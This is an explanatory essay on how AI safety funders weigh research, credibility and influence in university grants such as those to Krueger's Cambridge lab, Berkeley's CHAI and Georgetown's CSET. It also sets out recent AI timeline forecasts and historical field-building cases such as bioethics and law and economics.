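# How AI safety funders value academic credibility and influence

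## What a funder buys with an academic post, and why timing matters

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI systems from doing severe harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. A handful of philanthropic funders have supported the field since its early days, and some of their money goes to universities, where it pays for doctoral students, computing, fellowships and whole research centres. A university grant pays for research and may also give the field standing, so that other academics start to take the subject seriously and officials become more willing to listen to the people who work on it. Funders have given this standing as a reason for particular grants, though mostly as a judgement they haven't quantified. Standing also takes years to build, which matters a good deal if advanced AI is close.

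### One lab in Cambridge

In early 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker, agreed to grant up to $200,000 to David Krueger, an AI researcher whom the University of Cambridge had recently appointed to its Computational and Biological Learning Lab. Cambridge had already created and filled the post. The fund was paying for doctoral students and computers to go with it.

Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, explained the decision in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on 27 grants. His most direct reason was that many students who already cared about safety ended up in labs that worked on something else. Gleave had been telling applicants to put the quality of a programme ahead of the freedom to choose their topic. A safety lab at a strong university would remove that trade-off, and he guessed that it would save its graduates six months to a year of catching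 up on the subject. Much of the field had come to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. An academic lab could reach students with no such background and change how senior researchers thought. Gleave called this "perhaps the largest upside", though it was also one of the less certain ones.

That reasoning includes three different returns. The research return is the value of the findings a grant pays for. The credibility return is how much more seriously people take a subject or its researchers because of the grant, apart from any findings. The influence return is the change in what researchers, officials or companies do because of the grant, also apart from any findings.

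A grant can easily produce one of these returns without the others. Suppose Krueger's group shows that a common training method is unsafe, and engineers at one company read the paper and drop the method. That is a research return, even if nobody thinks any better of the field. Or suppose the papers are ignored, but other professors in the department stop thinking of AI safety as science fiction. If those professors carry on with the work they would have done anyway, the grant has produced only credibility. A grant can also produce influence alone. A strong student with no opinion about AI safety might join the lab because it has a funded place and enough processors, and then spend a career on the subject. That influence would come from the funding rather than the field's prestige.

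Credibility is also worth little to a funder until it influences someone, such as a colleague who changes topic or an official who takes the academic's call. Adding the full value of the credibility to the full value of the resulting influence therefore counts the same benefit twice. Training is also easy to double-count. The months that Gleave expected a committed student to save lead to extra research later, and drawing a student away from another subject counts as influence. Funders usually group all of this under field-building, meaning spending that aims to enlarge or strengthen a research field.

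The same grantmaking team described the grant again in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger*, and explicitly gave credibility as a reason for it, saying that backing one of Europe's first independent alignment groups could raise the profile of AI safety on the continent. But the outcomes the team reports are publications, which it considers pioneering. These are poor evidence of whether Europe's opinion of AI safety changed, though it may well have.

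Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, separately recommended $250,000 over four years for Krueger's machine learning research. Its public notice names Daniel Dewey as the grant investigator and places the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. It gives almost no other reason for the grant, so an outsider cannot tell which return Open Philanthropy wanted. According to the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* profile, Krueger thinks advanced AI poses a global coordination problem in which technical research "is unlikely to play a decisive" role. If he is right, judging his lab on its papers alone would leave out a lot.

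### Who pays, and how they decide

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures, but Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it also directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all causes. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building totaling $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with 2026 on track to pass $1 billion. Commitments in August 2026 alone were $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

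An informal bulletin on an effective altruism forum puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at roughly $400 million. The two numbers may differ because they cover different things. The bulletin's compiler added up the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general, so the total may include policy work that the organisation's own figure leaves out. It also excludes any grants that were never made public.

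The other funders are much smaller, and the figures for them are rougher. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors but also runs its own funds, directed more than $60 million in 2025, and its pace in the first half of 2026 implies roughly $350 million for the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million in 2025 and plans to give $20–40 million in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund gives roughly $3 million a year, mostly in grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. These funders sometimes split the cost of a grant. In Krueger's case, the Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed that the first $120,000 of anything it gave him would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund, which could have cut that fund's cost to $80,000.

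The burden of making a grant depends on the funder's size. Krueger's $200,000 was about an eighth of what the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in that round. Coefficient Giving's commitments for August 2026 were about 1,760 times the size of Krueger's grant, and its leadership says staff time, not money, is the main limit on its work. For a funder in that position, the burden of a small university grant is mostly the time staff spend evaluating it.

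That person is the grant investigator, who talks to the applicant, writes the case and recommends an amount. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers say in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they also reshape proposals, renew and enlarge grants to past recipients, and help create organisations they think are missing. A typical grant there now needs the agreement of one person besides the investigator. At the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, one manager wrote up each grant, and the managers scored it and voted.

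Either way, the grant has to clear a bar, which is the least expected good per dollar a funder will accept rather than save the money for something else. Gleave thought the Krueger grant "(barely) clears the bar" on its expected short-term impact alone. By short-term he meant the period before enough other senior researchers became available to supervise students, after which the lab might matter much less. Timing therefore mattered to the grant because the supply of supervisors could grow. Gleave's entry does not mention the arrival of advanced AI.

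Elsewhere in the same report, Gleave did put a price on researchers' time. Discussing a top-up for a doctoral student, he wrote that he would be very keen to buy an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time at $50, mildly in favour at $100 and inclined against at $200, though the right figure for a given person could be four times higher or lower. He also said that he would prefer ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research to eleven who each produce one. Both groups produce eleven units in total, but he preferred the smaller one because a bigger field spends more effort on communication, and because a field's reputation depends partly on the average reputation of its members, which affects who joins later. The second reason is a benefit from credibility, and it helped him choose between equal amounts of research, but he put no dollar figure on it.

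Funders know that many of these grants will achieve little. Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants may fail because a few may achieve a great deal. Suppose a funder makes twenty grants of $200,000 to new labs, and nineteen of them produce some decent papers but change nobody's opinion. If the twentieth turns a leading department towards AI safety, the portfolio is a success provided that this one result was worth more than the $4 million that all twenty cost. Gains in standing plausibly follow this pattern, since a field's reputation can depend on a few people and places. Gleave's preference for the top twenty or so universities fits this pattern, because he expected labs elsewhere to attract weaker applicants and to be worse placed to influence the field. However, hits-based reasoning can excuse almost any single failure, so an appraiser can learn very little about whether the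 strategy is sound from one lab that has had no visible influence.

### How much time there may be

In AI safety, "timelines" are people's probabilities for when AI will reach some major milestone, and "short timelines" put much of the probability within a few years. One common milestone is transformative AI, which Open Philanthropy defined in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, reports that the organisation then saw at least a 10% chance of this by 2036. That left as much as a 90% chance that a professor appointed in 2016 would have two full decades to work. The organisation was also unsure which policies would help, since tighter regulation might reduce the risk or make it worse, so it paid for academic research, new institutions and training, which made good sense given that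 uncertainty and the time it seemed to have.

The AI forecasts published in 2026 are much further apart than experts' views usually are. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written on 10 November for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will more likely than not arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world without any AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, reports much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 2047. These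 are the years in which respondents expected most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A December 2024 survey of published AI researchers by AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, produced a date between these two forecasts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says the researchers saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

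Wording explains some of this gap, but the two groups also disagree about how fast AI is moving. Beating the top experts is, if anything, a harder test than beating the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures authors give it up to a 65% chance of happening before 2028. The price cap and the need for a panel to agree would add some delay, but hardly two decades.

The shortest timelines have moved quickly. In April, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for the lesser milestone of an automated coder, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They were swayed most by a November report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose researchers spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that progress there was roughly twice as fast as its historical rate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly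 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and OpenAI researchers found only a small increase when they used a similar measure on their own models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. The blogger Zvi thinks the shift towards shorter timelines is right, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The AI Futures dates also assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose, an assumption the group adopted for all its forecasts in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

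Even so, 2050 is not a safe planning date. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey before the METR report came out. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that experts had underestimated the pace, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it by more. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast about mid-century, but the errors were in the same direction. The panel's forecasts also cover a wide range of dates. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039.

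If a funder backs a new lab today, the university's name is useful from the first day and may be enough to gain the lab some access. The other benefits take years. A British doctorate takes three or four years, so a student who starts in autumn 2027 will finish in 2030 or 2031, and will need several more years before being able to train others or advise a minister. On the expert panel's median date, that student has about twenty years after graduating to use whatever standing the lab has built. On the AI Futures view, AI that a company would rather rely on than the best human research team will probably exist by the end of the student's first term, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

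Coefficient Giving's leadership has set up a team to plan for short AI timelines, while maintaining that most of its work is worth doing under long timelines too. Berger and Oehlsen wrote of having to build new fields of science and practice "on a deadline". Academic fields do not usually grow that way, and the funders disagree about when the deadline is.

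## What funders have said they were paying for

Funders rarely separate research, credibility and influence when they explain a grant, so readers have to do it themselves. One useful test is to suppose that all the grantee's papers had no value as research. If a stated reason for the grant would no longer hold, the funder was paying for research. If it would still hold because somebody would act differently, such as a student choosing a new field, it concerns influence. If people would only think better of the subject, it concerns credibility. It also helps to ask what record would show, a few years later, whether the funder was right.

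The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is a good test case because funders have backed it for quite different reasons. In the same 2021 round that funded Krueger's lab, the Long-Term Future Fund gave CHAI $48,000 for two research engineers. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, thought it would be very unfortunate if good alignment researchers had to spend their time on engineering unrelated to alignment. This is a research reason, because it would not hold if the papers were worthless. It is also easy to check, since the researchers would know within a year whether the engineers had saved them any time.

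Credibility needs more careful appraisal because funders mention it in two ways. Sometimes they hope that a grant will raise the standing of a subject, which is a credibility return. Often, though, they are praising standing that the grantee already has. A famous professor's reputation may well make a grant more likely to work, but it existed before the grant and so isn't one of the grant's benefits.

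### Berkeley's new centre

Earlier in 2016, before Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CHAI, Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained why the organisation was about to make the subject a priority. He wrote that leading researchers in AI and machine learning would ideally take leading roles in thinking through the risks, but he felt that the culture and institutions of those fields gave them little incentive to do so. His list of things to fund included academic centres, workshops, individual researchers and open calls for proposals.

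Karnofsky also thought a funder could damage the standing of AI risk research. If Open Philanthropy promoted particular lines of research without support from leading researchers, people might take work on AI risk less seriously. Publicity could also encourage premature regulation and turn researchers who opposed that regulation against any discussion of risk. Funders who list credibility among the benefits of their work can easily forget that the work may also reduce it.

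Karnofsky's team asked 35 researchers to discuss their views on AI safety, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, and most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question. But a few prominent people whom the team suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably made AI safety look better regarded than it was. The conversations still provided a rough baseline for the field's standing in 2016, and repeating them with the same people a few years later would have been an inexpensive way to look for a change.

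Open Philanthropy then recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI under Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. The other investigators came from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy expected the centre to make it much easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers on it. This is a reason based on influence, and somebody could check it by following the careers of people who passed through the centre. Open Philanthropy also thought that researchers already working on safety might have more time for it and do better work, which is a research reason.

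The credibility reason was that Open Philanthropy hoped a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. This is much harder to check, because Open Philanthropy did not describe what a solid place would look like. It could mean papers at the main conferences, professorships, or just that a doctoral student could mention the subject to a supervisor without embarrassment, and these could easily happen years apart.

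Open Philanthropy gave two further reasons that fall outside the three returns. It had the impression, from an unfinished study of how fields grow, that new academic centres were very common in successful philanthropic field-building. This made success more plausible, though centres may also have been common in fields that failed. It also wanted to support Russell's work in general. He seemed more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, and he was an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. Russell already had that reputation, so the return would be whatever part of it carried over to AI safety.

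Russell already had some money, including about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of it was committed or soon would be. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not plan to announce such a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. Russell had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for roughly $7–10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because it expected stiff competition and thought long-term support would help him recruit.

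### A forecast about reputation

Open Philanthropy was experimenting with numerical forecasts at the time and published one with the Berkeley grant. It gave a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that one or more of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider the centre to have a reasonably good reputation in the field. This is the only probability in the main cases that concerns reputation.

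The forecast would have failed if CHAI had become famous but spent only $1.8 million, because both conditions had to hold. The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, so unless CHAI spent it faster at the start, the centre needed nearly $900,000 a year from other sources to reach the threshold. Russell thought CHAI could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year if fully funded, and later about $7 million a year. The 50% was therefore partly a guess about fundraising, and Open Philanthropy must have thought the chance of a good reputation was at least 50% and probably higher.

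The condition on reputation was also easy to meet, because only one adviser had to think well of the centre. Russell was well regarded before it opened, so an adviser could have approved of it in 2018 even if no machine learning researcher had changed their mind about AI safety. Open Philanthropy could have forecast the grant's effect on credibility better by making predictions about people with no stake in the grant. For example, it could have predicted how many of the 25 researchers from 2016 would be willing to supervise a safety thesis in 2018.

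Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the result. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) explains that staff log such forecasts in an internal database and usually score them when a grant comes up for renewal. The scorer is typically the person who made the forecast. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false, while 487 were overdue. Prieto acknowledges that people who score their own predictions may resolve ambiguous cases in their own favour, and "reasonably good reputation" is a very ambiguous condition.

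The forecast probably came true. An informal review of 2018, written for donors and drawing on accounts that CHAI had shared, put the centre's 2019 budget at around $3 million. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support at a higher level. Neither fact is conclusive, because a 2019 budget doesn't show what CHAI was spending in August 2018, and funders can renew a grant for many reasons.

An outsider could have learned little about the forecaster's skill even from a published result. Prieto uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). A 50% forecast therefore scores 0.25 whatever happens. It is informative only when combined with many other 50% forecasts, to check whether the events they predict happen about half the time.

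### What CHAI reported, and what came next

CHAI treated credibility as an aim of its own. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) lists "legitimacy building" as one of four goals for the centre's wider work among AI researchers, separate from "intellectual recruitment", which is close to influence. CHAI's researchers aimed to be open about wanting to reduce risk, both in their papers and in person, to make it easier for others to publish and write funding proposals on the subject. They sent most of their papers to the most selective mainstream conferences for the same reason. Russell believes this helped make AI safety a respectable field within AI.

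Some of the report's evidence relates directly to the reasons Open Philanthropy gave in 2016. Attendance at CHAI's annual workshop rose from 30 in 2017 to 50, then 90, then 150 in 2020, and a little over half of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work because of it. That suggests influence, but past participants recommended whom to invite, and the 2020 workshop was online, which made it much easier to attend. The admissions committee of Berkeley's AI lab also noticed more applicants mentioning CHAI, but Russell doesn't say how many, and several CHAI investigators sat on that committee.

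The most persuasive evidence is that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of CHAI's first doctoral students, accepted an assistant professorship at MIT. As far as CHAI knew, he was the first person to get a faculty job at a major university with a job talk about misalignment risks, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend. A hiring committee that chooses badly wastes a scarce post, so its decision is better evidence of academic standing than a workshop survey. However, MIT may have hired him for his 33 publications and only tolerated the topic.

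*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) covers the next 18 months and emphasises public recognition more. In that time, CHAI's researchers published 54 papers, and six students finished doctorates and took jobs at places such as DeepMind, MIT and Stanford. Russell became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, which reached an audience in the tens of millions. But he was a distinguished professor with a successful book, and the BBC might have invited him even without the centre.

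According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, Open Philanthropy recommended another $200,000 in November 2019 for research by graduate students and postdocs. The full renewal was for $11,955,246 over five years, a figure that Open Philanthropy updated in April 2024. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than double the original rate. The published case for the renewal, one sentence long, is that more money over several years would let CHAI expand its research and its training of students.

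The notice does not mention reputation, the place of safety within machine learning or the 2016 forecast. Perhaps Open Philanthropy thought that CHAI had already established safety within machine learning and that another $12 million would add little to that. It is at least as likely that staff had stopped writing long public explanations, so the shorter web page is not good evidence of a change in strategy.

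Open Philanthropy also recommended $17,000 to the publicity firm Press Shop to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which explains the risks of advanced AI to general readers. The grant funded no research, so it could only help if more people read about the book's argument, took it more seriously or acted on it. The grant was about a thousandth of what Open Philanthropy recommended for CHAI across the three grants.

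Russell's 2020 report quotes Judea Pearl, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, who wrote that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". Funders rarely get such a clear statement that a senior researcher has changed his mind. However, publishers usually collect endorsements from advance copies, so the publicity money may not have helped persuade him.

Founders Pledge made the plainest appeal to credibility when it recommended CHAI to donors. In *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, it argues that AI safety is controversial, especially where it concerns global catastrophe, so CHAI's ability to give the topic "academic legitimacy" is likely to be especially valuable. It divides CHAI's work into research, field-building and thought leadership, which includes Russell's talks, his book and his advice to governments. It doesn't list legitimacy separately, presumably because legitimacy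 is supposed to help with all three.

This is weaker support than it looks, because Founders Pledge did not judge CHAI independently. It relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for expertise and background research, and it cites the 2016 grant page for its claim about Russell's unusual focus on extreme risks. On whether CHAI was helping the technical field to grow, it deferred to Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, who had seen some evidence of this by 2017. The two organisations' praise for CHAI's standing is therefore mostly one opinion. Unusually, Founders Pledge also gives a cost for CHAI's in-person workshop, about $1,000 per person, which would be $85,000 for the 85 people it counts at the 2019 workshop. It did not estimate what the meetings were worth.

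### Cambridge and the lawyers

The Long-Term Future Fund gave a fraction of the money Open Philanthropy did but published much longer explanations of its reasons. When Adam Gleave recommended the grant for Krueger's lab, he thought that CHAI was the only academic lab with a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety, and that the field needed many more such labs. Cambridge met his preference for a top-20 university and was strong in Bayesian machine learning, though he would have been even more enthusiastic about a lab at Stanford or MIT.

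His practical reasons were about research. The Cambridge group had only about two graphics processors per student, spread across small machines, and a current student told Gleave that the shortage limited experiments and wasted time. Krueger's job offer came after many funding deadlines, so students applying that year could not get most of the usual scholarships. An appraiser could check those points within months, but Gleave did not say how anyone would recognise the wider effect on the field.

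Gleave's reasoning doesn't set a minimum on what the lab's long-run credibility was worth to him, because he thought the short-term impact was just enough to justify the grant. A few colleagues might change their minds that soon, but most of the value of the lab's standing would come later. If he had thought the research and training were worth only $150,000 at the fund's usual standard, and had recommended the full $200,000 because the lab would change how Cambridge thought about safety, we could infer that he valued that change at $50,000 or more.

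Gleave also worried that Krueger might spend the unrestricted grant on a student whom the fund would not have chosen. He accepted this risk because Krueger needed to make offers quickly and had good reason to pick strong students. The more freedom a professor has, the harder it is to predict the lab's credibility, which depends on people the funder never meets.

In the same round, the fund gave the Legal Priorities Project $135,000 for two researchers and an operations hire. The project does legal research from the standpoint of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. One researcher planned to study research that could be used for harm as well as good, and the other the protection of future generations in constitutional law. This was not an AI safety grant, but it is relevant because Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the fund, discussed academic standing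 more directly than any other grantmaker in these cases.

Eth usually distrusted judging people by their credentials. He made an exception here because the project aimed to influence policymakers, and he felt that officials and legal scholars are much more inclined to take an idea seriously from someone with prestigious qualifications. One of the hires had a law degree from Harvard. Beyond this existing prestige, he thought the project itself would give longtermist ideas some academic credibility and so improve their reputation.

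Yet Eth suspected that academic arguments are "rarely causal in policies being enacted", even when politicians cite them as the justification. The two opinions are compatible, since a minister could give a Harvard lawyer an hour and then do what the party had already decided. If that is how policy usually works, credentials provide access but little influence. Eth still recommended the grant because he thought the project's approach was plausible enough to try, its indirect effects would probably be good, and a failure would be informative about a new kind of organisation.

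Eth made a related point about Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher who studied what animal brains and evolution might reveal about AI. He thought her work got less attention than its quality deserved, and that independent research in general struggles to get noticed because it has weaker links to the organisations and networks that would circulate it. By this account, belonging to an institution can help good work reach readers even if the institution's name impresses nobody, and an appraiser could easily mistake this benefit for prestige.

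### Georgetown and the security establishment

The largest of these grants went to people whom government officials already listened to. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on national security and new technologies that would focus first on AI. That is ten times the first Berkeley grant and 275 times the most that Krueger's lab could receive from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy said the grant was this large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment.

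In its case for funding CSET, Open Philanthropy argued that if AI kept advancing quickly, governments would face growing demands to act, and the details of their response could matter a great deal. It also thought that people in national security and foreign policy often focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and might make an arms race worse. It considered giving policymakers good advice over the long run one of the most promising ways to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Nearly all of this reasoning is about influence, in that CSET's research mattered because officials would use it.

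CSET drew credibility from its staff. Jason Matheny, its first director, had run the US intelligence community's research agency and sat on a national commission on AI created by Congress. Based on several conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking, Open Philanthropy believed that the relevant circles respected him and considered him credible. His founding team included a former senior CIA analyst and a former chief judge of the military appeals court. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

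Open Philanthropy looked for better evidence of Matheny's standing than it had planned to use at Berkeley. Its Berkeley forecast relied on its own technical advisers, but for Matheny it spoke to people from the communities he would be advising, who are better placed to judge whether officials will listen to him. However, people tend to be polite about a respected former colleague, and Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it spoke to or what they told it.

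CSET's three main goals were to assess technology developments around the world, produce reports and briefings with practical options for policymakers, and prepare staff and students for important policy jobs. Somebody could count the briefings and follow the careers, but Open Philanthropy published no targets for either and no forecast like the one for Berkeley. Staff probably still recorded some forecasts, because Prieto reports an average of about one prediction per $1 million in grants across the organisation, and larger grants tended to have more.

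Open Philanthropy published its reservations about CSET. It thought CSET might be premature, because the risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood, which made it hard to give useful advice. It also worried that CSET would draw attention to the subject and do harm by bringing on regulation too early. This is sign uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether an outcome would be good or bad rather than about its size. Credibility adds to this worry, because officials are more likely to follow bad advice from a think tank they respect. Open Philanthropy took some comfort from its belief that CSET shared its caution about regulation.

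Open Philanthropy's other serious reservation was that Matheny's leadership was a substantial part of the case, and it wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. The 2016 hope for Berkeley was that AI safety would gain a settled place within machine learning that would outlast Russell. A benefit that depends on one person's reputation can end suddenly, so an appraiser should spread it over a much shorter period than a lasting change in the field.

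### The missing number

The table sets out what each funder published about standing and what somebody could use to check its reasons.

| Grant | Terms | Stated reasons that involve standing | What somebody could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI launch, Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 over five years | A solid place for safety within machine learning; Russell's reputation | Researchers' careers; the two-year forecast, if Open Philanthropy released the result |
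| CHAI renewal, Open Philanthropy | $11,955,246 over five years | None | Growth in research and student training |
| Publicity for *Human Compatible*, Open Philanthropy | $17,000 | None | Sales and press coverage |
| Krueger's lab, Long-Term Future Fund | Up to $200,000 | A change in senior researchers' thinking; a top university's influence on the field | Students' backgrounds and later jobs; colleagues' choice of topics |
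| Krueger's research, Open Philanthropy | $250,000 over four years | None | No stated outcome |
| Legal Priorities Project, Long-Term Future Fund | $135,000 | Credentials that win a hearing; academic credibility for longtermism | Whether officials and legal scholars use the research |
| CSET launch, Open Philanthropy | $55 million over five years | Matheny's standing in security circles | Briefings given; staff and students in policy jobs |

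None of these published rationales quantifies credibility, whether in dollars, in researchers' hours or as a share of what the funder hoped to gain. That includes the rationale from Founders Pledge, which appealed to credibility most explicitly. The grantmakers did quantify other things. Gleave priced an hour of a junior researcher's time, and Open Philanthropy gave odds on CHAI's budget.

The funders also said little about whose opinion needed to change, or by how much. "Senior researchers" could mean the twenty people in one Cambridge department or several thousand across the world, and a $200,000 grant might change opinion in the first group but have no visible effect on the second. None of them said how soon the gain in standing would come or how long it would last.

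Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the first Berkeley grant are consistent with very different estimates of how much it spent on credibility. An appraiser could decide that credibility made up 5% of what Open Philanthropy hoped to get from the grant, which would put that spending at about $278,000, or 80%, which would put it at about $4.4 million.

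## Whether academic standing changes who listens

The funders mostly hoped to reach other researchers and government officials. A respected academic post affects each audience through several steps, any of which can fail.

To influence other researchers, the post first has to make the subject safe for their careers. A doctoral student who wants an academic career will hesitate to write a thesis that hiring committees might not take seriously, and a professor with a permanent job at Cambridge or Berkeley is some evidence that they will. Students then join the lab, publish and apply for jobs. Senior colleagues see the work at seminars, and some of them reconsider the subject or start supervising theses on it. This process can stop early if the subject is safe only inside that one lab and its graduates find no posts elsewhere. Students may also take the funded place and then leave for better-paid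 work on something else, and senior colleagues can come to respect the professor without reconsidering the subject.

Officials may read a report because it carries a university's name, while leaving many others unread. If an official likes the report, its author may get a meeting, and the official may eventually put the idea into a bill or rules. But an official can read a report without believing it, or believe it and lack the power to act. *How Research Affects Policy*, an economics paper about political leaders, similarly distinguishes between valuing research, changing one's beliefs because of it and acting on it, and notes how little is known about whether leaders do these things.

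A made-up example shows why the steps after reading matter. Suppose officials read 20% of reports on a subject, meet with researchers about a tenth of those, and adopt an idea from one meeting in twenty. One report in 1,000 then changes policy. If a university's name doubles the share of reports read and affects nothing else, the rate rises to one in 500, but a funder would still have to pay for many reports before noticing the difference.

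### How young fields won acceptance

Most of the evidence about researchers is historical. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for lessons that Open Philanthropy could apply to AI safety. He found that the obvious ways to build an academic field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and new centres, often work. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but the other fields much more quickly, and he warns that his impressions of the other fields are more likely to be mistaken.

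American bioethics grew quickly. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised ethical questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on, so theologians and philosophers took them up. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the Hastings Center, founded in 1969. In 1971, the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser estimates the early funding at $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics.

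Officials also listened to bioethicists, who had already established themselves as the experts when government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s. A presidential commission published a model law for hospital ethics committees, and the share of hospitals with such a committee rose from about 4% in a 1983 survey to 60% in 1985.

The new centres had very little competition, so their prestige may not fully explain this. Muehlhauser quotes a 2013 history by Baker, which argues that the American Medical Association had for decades left ethical judgements to each doctor, creating "a vacuum of moral authority". European medical societies kept their authority. Dutch doctors, for example, negotiated euthanasia practices with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. AI safety in 2016 looked more like the American case, judging by Karnofsky's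 view that machine learning researchers had little incentive to think about the risks. The resemblance is weaker now that the leading AI companies employ their own safety researchers, whom officials can consult instead of academics.

Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, took much longer. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s and was entering the academic mainstream by the 1980s. Its main organiser, Henry Manne, ran economics seminars for judges, and by 1990 two-fifths of federal judges had attended one. He also set up fellowships for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows got academic jobs.

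This case has the clearest example of standing at one university affecting another. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had established the subject, other law schools felt pressure to keep up. Eight of them gained programmes or centres between 1986 and 1989 with money from the conservative John M. Olin Foundation. Olin and similar foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million in 1985–89, which seems a small sum for getting so many schools to follow. However, the field also offered unusually easy research. A later dean of Chicago's law school recalled getting tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Young academics therefore had good reason to join even if the field's standing at Harvard didn't matter to them.

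The rest of the conservative legal movement did badly at first. Donors had paid for regional law firms that relied on local businessmen, who tended to drop their free-market principles when state intervention helped their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that urged the movement to compete at universities, improve its moral reputation and prepare for a long intellectual struggle. Foundations moved their money, and a second generation of firms won important Supreme Court cases. But Horowitz also told donors to organise by issue and move close to Washington, so reputation alone can't explain the firms' success.

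American geriatrics shows how a field can grow without relying on prestige. The John A. Hartford Foundation began building it up in the early 1980s and had made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012. Geriatrics already had its own journals and professional societies when the foundation started, so the foundation was enlarging an accepted specialty. It also worked with grantees to get questions on geriatrics into medical licensing exams, which gives medical schools a reason to teach the subject whatever their professors think of it.

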